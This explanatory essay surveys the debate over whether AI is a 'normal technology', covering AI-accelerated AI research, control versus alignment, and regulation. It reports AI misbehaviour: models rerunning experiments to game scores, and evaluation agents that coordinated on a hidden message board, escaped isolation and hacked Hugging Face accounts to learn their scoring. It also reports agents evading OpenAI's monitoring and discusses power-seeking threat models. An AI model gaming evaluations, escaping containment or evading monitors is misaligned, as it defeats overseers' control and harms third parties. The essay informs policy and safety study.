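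Cotra also pointed out that she and Narayanan were asking about different dates. It may take decades for the most conservative hospital or court to adopt AI, but the first disastrous use could come much sooner, because criminals don't wait for regulators' approval. Narayanan agreed that there could be massive risks before full automation, especially from engineered pandemics. If a trial showed AI guiding high-school students through making smallpox, he could see a case for some version of a pause, provided it would keep the capability from attackers. He would therefore treat such a result as a reason to act at once, though he and Kapoor deny that AGI would be one.

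The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to Narayanan's kind of skepticism. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, he argues that the best skeptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than believers in superintelligence expect, not that it will go in a different direction. He finds none of these arguments conclusive, so he wants public decisions to take seriously the chance that the believers are right. He also thinks the believers have the better record of forecasting AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year.

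Narayanan and Kapoor can concede the direction, since their thesis is about speed. Williams praises the accuracy of a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor also call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say that its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. A good record of predicting what AI can do is thus weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what society will do with it. Williams's point about policy still holds, because a government has to plan for more than the median outcome.

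### AI that improves AI

Slow diffusion is least reassuring when AI companies use their own models. A company using AI to build better AI can deploy a new model the day it is ready, to some of the most skilled users in the world, without first satisfying a regulator. This removes most of the delays between invention and diffusion, which makes recursive self-improvement the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis.

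Narayanan and Kapoor have changed how they treat the possibility that AI will improve itself. In April 2025 they expected automation to take a gradually larger role in AI research. A month later they accepted that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects and called for early-warning systems, while noting that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis held even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. By July 2026 Narayanan was making an exception for self-improvement, though he said he was not very worried about it. He has also said that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, would deserve regulation.

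The last two positions are in some tension, because faster research shouldn't threaten the framework if the important limits lie outside the research. If faster research could threaten it, Narayanan and Kapoor must be relying partly on limits to the research itself.

Two tests in 2026 suggested that those limits remained. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

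The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half the model budget unspent. A repeat of one of the two attempts with a different model and agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Narayanan was a co-author of the study, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the newsletter post about it, acknowledges that his and Kapoor's known position could have influenced the research. They recruited collaborators who did not all share their views.

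Epoch AI, which has no such stake in the thesis, got a similar result by another method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, which Fable described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Newer models that had probably seen the published paper still didn't match the human method, although Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

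In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

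Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier rate.

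Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because easy ideas run out. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, and with METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives a little over threefold.

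Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance that Narayanan and Kapoor invoke, helps explain how AI could make researchers ten times as productive even though agents can't produce one acceptable paper. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Making half the work a hundred times faster only about doubles the overall pace. A tenfold gain is possible only if the part that AI doesn't speed up originally took no more than a tenth of researchers' time. Choosing a good question and recognizing a dead end might fit into that tenth, so people could still be essential even if AI did most of the work.

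METR also had data on unreleased models, which may be better at research than the models in the two tests. Its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect rapid progress, but they doubt that this progress will carry over to research as a whole.

### Whether self-improvement is a threshold under another name

Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra, the company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. She concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk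 of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

This differs from AGI in ways that fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It is a rate of progress inside one company, which outsiders can measure if they have enough access. A company can reach it while its agents still fail at open-ended research, and nothing special happens at exactly twice the old speed. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is no sudden jump, only growth that becomes very steep. Its members compare this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

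Narayanan and Kapoor can still claim that AGI is not a milestone, but the reassurance that came with that claim is harder to defend, because a gradual process can still leave too little time to respond. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. Narayanan answered in 2025 that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. That is plausible for hospitals and factories, but a system could do serious harm before many people have adopted it.

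In the same conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could see AI companies handing their systems team leadership, purchasing decisions and control of large sums of money. He called that "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views." METR's assessment gave outsiders a limited view inside one company. It covered research speed, and most of the best evidence was blacked out.

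## Whether ordinary institutions can keep AI under control

A model normally can't do much in a bank or hospital until someone connects it to the institution's systems, however quickly AI companies improve their models. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for familiar safeguards starts from this fact. They argue less against Brundage, who wants stronger versions of these safeguards, than against people who think no such safeguard could control a sufficiently capable system.

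### Capability and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the feared loss of control as having two steps, in which more capable systems first gain more power to change their surroundings and people then lose control of them. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they focus on alignment, which means training a system not to act against human interests even if it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step. For example, a model that can find flaws in a bank's software has little power over the bank if it has no network connection and no authority to make payments.

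Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as they do in financial markets. Monitoring alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and designers can make its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either that person would start approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival.

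Some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power, which is a weak point in the case for relying on ordinary institutions to control AI. A system good enough at hacking can take access nobody gave it, and a sufficiently persuasive one could talk people into granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In cybersecurity, they expect defenders to benefit from AI at least as much as attackers do.

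### Why they expect businesses and regulators to cope

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will do much to keep AI under control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They give self-driving cars as a favourable example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and its parent company, General Motors, then gave up on robotaxis. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Regulation was light, but several state and local agencies could gather evidence and threaten to revoke a licence.

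They also argue that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful. It points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. Its developer took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Grok had no control over anything critical, so the example doesn't refute the claim about high-stakes uses, but it shows that a system can keep its users after a public embarrassment.

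Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulators of particular industries to deal with competition between companies. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by skimping on safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument that ordinary institutions can control AI. Recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, and competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on them more heavily. Market forces did not protect the public, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why cars turned out differently partly by how easily people can trace the harm. A car crash damages the manufacturer's reputation at once, but researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. Transport regulators have also had more than a century to develop standards. Some uses of AI will resemble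 cars and others will resemble social media, so the essay gives reason for confidence only where people can see the harm and identify its cause. It also does not cover military AI.

### Catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, then ruled out an impact after taking more measurements. They argue that forecasting nuclear war is different because further observation can't remove most of the uncertainty.

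They also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. A New York City Council hearing in October 2026 fits this complaint. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that former AI company insiders said humanity was more likely than not to lose control, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. However, the companies' inability to estimate the risk does not show that it is small.

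The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. There is also no precise model for the erosion of social trust, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. The group compares their reasoning to that of people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

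This shows that the two kinds of risk differ only in degree. It doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore misalignment, which the AI Futures Project admits is its own interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more research and early-warning systems, but they resist restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The asteroid example makes waiting for evidence look less risky than it may be, because astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path and nobody knows how long the equivalent period would be for AI.

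### Resilience and nonproliferation

Since nobody can say which view of AI is right, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong. They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- **Strengthening society in general.** This includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond.** Governments would fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, cooperate internationally and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems.
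- **Preparing for particular dangers.** Examples are early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
- **Spreading AI and its oversight more widely.** Governments would encourage competition, open models and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

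Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation, or limiting who can build and obtain powerful AI models, would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training them keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could have similar effects. To counter AI-written scam emails, Narayanan and Kapoor would improve spam filters and browser warnings rather than try to build a model that refuses to write them, since a model can't distinguish a scam from marketing without information about how its user plans to use the text.

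The AI Futures Project finds it odd to claim that spreading AI widely would help governments respond quickly. It compares this to sanctions, asking whether a government could tighten them more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and expects corporate AI to become dangerous well before open models do.

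"AI as Normal Technology" asks policymakers to "improve their readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes," although people often read the phrase "normal technology" as a promise that institutions will adapt without help. Kapoor and colleagues went further in November 2026, when they launched the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit research organization. They describe institutions as a source of stability but say they need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. STABL plans to look for early signs that AI is automating AI research, and to study how to remove bottlenecks such as slow drug trials. Its founders are still asking for a kind of readiness, even though they reject the word AGI as a guide to policy.

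### Whether control can work without alignment

The AI Futures Project accepts that methods such as monitoring and limited access are valuable while AI is close to human ability. It doubts they will keep working after that, and compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. An intelligence agency facing such an opponent also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of aligning an AI.

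Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders have advantages a spy agency lacks. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, test it repeatedly and use other AI systems to detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem. Whether they are right depends on how far a system's abilities exceed those of people working with AI tools, and they don't expect that gap to become large.

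The two camps have since narrowed their disagreement. In November 2025 they jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, which calls alignment unsolved and advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both camps oppose letting current AI control critical systems on its own. They still disagree about "strong AGI", which the article defines as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anyone develops and deploys it within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. Their confidence in control therefore depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives.

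The AI Futures Project also criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for declining to plan beyond the period their essay describes. The two argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have prepared for electricity. The group replies that societies regularly regret delay, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance, and that a danger fifty years away would still threaten our children. Many resilience measures are a form of early preparation, but for shocks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor offer little to someone who wants to start working now on controlling a system far more capable than people.

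### Watters's objection from the other side

The education technology writer Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects that the word "normal" makes AI sound inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word to counter stories of doom, but Watters thinks it implies that technology always leads to progress and that people have to accept the result. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in the United States after the Second World War. On this view, companies and governments make choices about AI that the public is entitled to refuse.

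Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and the essay explicitly rejects the idea that technology determines its own course. It also warns about inequality, surveillance and worse working conditions. But her objection still has force against the essay's policies, which count wider use of AI as generally good. STABL's launch essay criticizes people who treat preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself, and it would give little support to a school that wanted to keep chatbots out altogether.

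### LeCun's confidence in design

LeCun dismisses catastrophic risk for a different reason. In the essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* quotes the essay's central claim: "Intelligence does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it." In an interview with TIME, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterous."

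The usual reply, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a system could seek power without having an instinct for it. Money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may seek them to achieve whatever goal it has. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them.

LeCun's answer is to build safety into the goals. In an interview carried by AIPressRoom, he said that building such a system without guardrails would be "extremely stupid", like building a powerful car with no brakes. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes his proposed design, which adds safety rules to planning with a world model. Roughly, the system predicts the state *s* that its actions would produce and chooses the actions that minimize *T*(*s*) + *G*(*s*), where *T* measures how far *s* is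 from completing the task and *G* adds a penalty for breaking safety rules.

The design would be only as safe as its predictions and its rules. If the world model doesn't predict an injury, *G* adds no penalty for it, and if nobody wrote a rule against some kind of harm, nothing makes the system avoid it. LeCun acknowledged in the interview that nobody had yet demonstrated such a system. In 2026 he also said that systems that can't predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous, and by his account that includes almost all of today's agents. His optimism about systems that haven't been built is therefore little reason to relax about the ones companies are running now.

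### Marcus's case for regulation

Marcus doubts that AGI is close but still wants strong regulation. His proposals to the US Senate in May 2023 included a safety review before wide release, similar to the one for medicines, and an agency that could monitor and recall AI products.

He agrees with much of Brundage's complaint about companies checking their own safety, and would go further than Brundage on approval before release. His position is useful in this dispute because it holds even if he is wrong about when AGI will arrive. If it arrives sooner than he expects, the regulators he wants will be more necessary.

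### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agents reached four accounts, and researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

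Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed neuroscientist Anil Seth's criticism of a popular retelling that attributed feelings and a civilization to the agents. Seth argued that such language distracts people from OpenAI's failure to seal the agents off from other computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan largely agreed that this was a security failure. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. They still think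 extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

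In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, the outside evaluator METR reported in October that agents could avoid OpenAI's July monitoring system in several ways. It also found that when the tests began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such training for its most capable models.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

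Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still clumsy and did little damage. The strong public reaction also fits their view that society pushes back before a technology becomes uncontrollable. But the reasons for confidence in their original essay hardly applied. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so they had no customers who might leave and no industry regulator overseeing their use. The agents also gained access by hacking, so their capability gave them power nobody had meant to grant.

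The incident gives Brundage's side good evidence that a leading company can neglect precautions it knows about, and that outsiders find gaps its own staff have left open. It isn't evidence that well-built controls would fail, since OpenAI didn't have them in place. LeCun is right that the agents needed no urge to dominate, but lacking one does little to guarantee safety, because trying to find out how a test was scored was enough to lead them to attack.

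### Brundage's proposals and the resilience list

When the argument turns to particular policies, Brundage is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than their general positions suggest.

| Policy | Brundage | Narayanan and Kapoor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Wants auditors to have deep access to companies' systems and practices | Want independent audits during and after training | Agree |
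| Transparency | Wants outsiders to verify companies' safety claims | Want companies to disclose safety measures and incidents | Agree |
| Government expertise | Wanted more money for the US AI Safety Institute | Want more technical staff and better tracking of AI | Agree |
| Approval before each release | Doubts that it would often be right | Oppose licences to build or distribute powerful AI | Mostly agree |
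| Form of regulation | Called for comprehensive US regulation | Prefer rules for each industry and several regulators | Differ |
| Chip export controls | Wanted more money for the office that oversees them | Class them as nonproliferation | Conflict |

Agreement on audits has grown since the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor used to focus on deployment, but they now call for governance standards inside AI companies, which brings them much closer to Brundage's position.

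Views on chip controls are harder to reconcile because the two sides expect different timescales. If decisive advances are a few years away, as Brundage thinks, controls that slow other countries for two years could matter a great deal, even if those countries then get around them. If the largest effects will take decades, a two-year delay achieves little, and the market concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear would last much longer.
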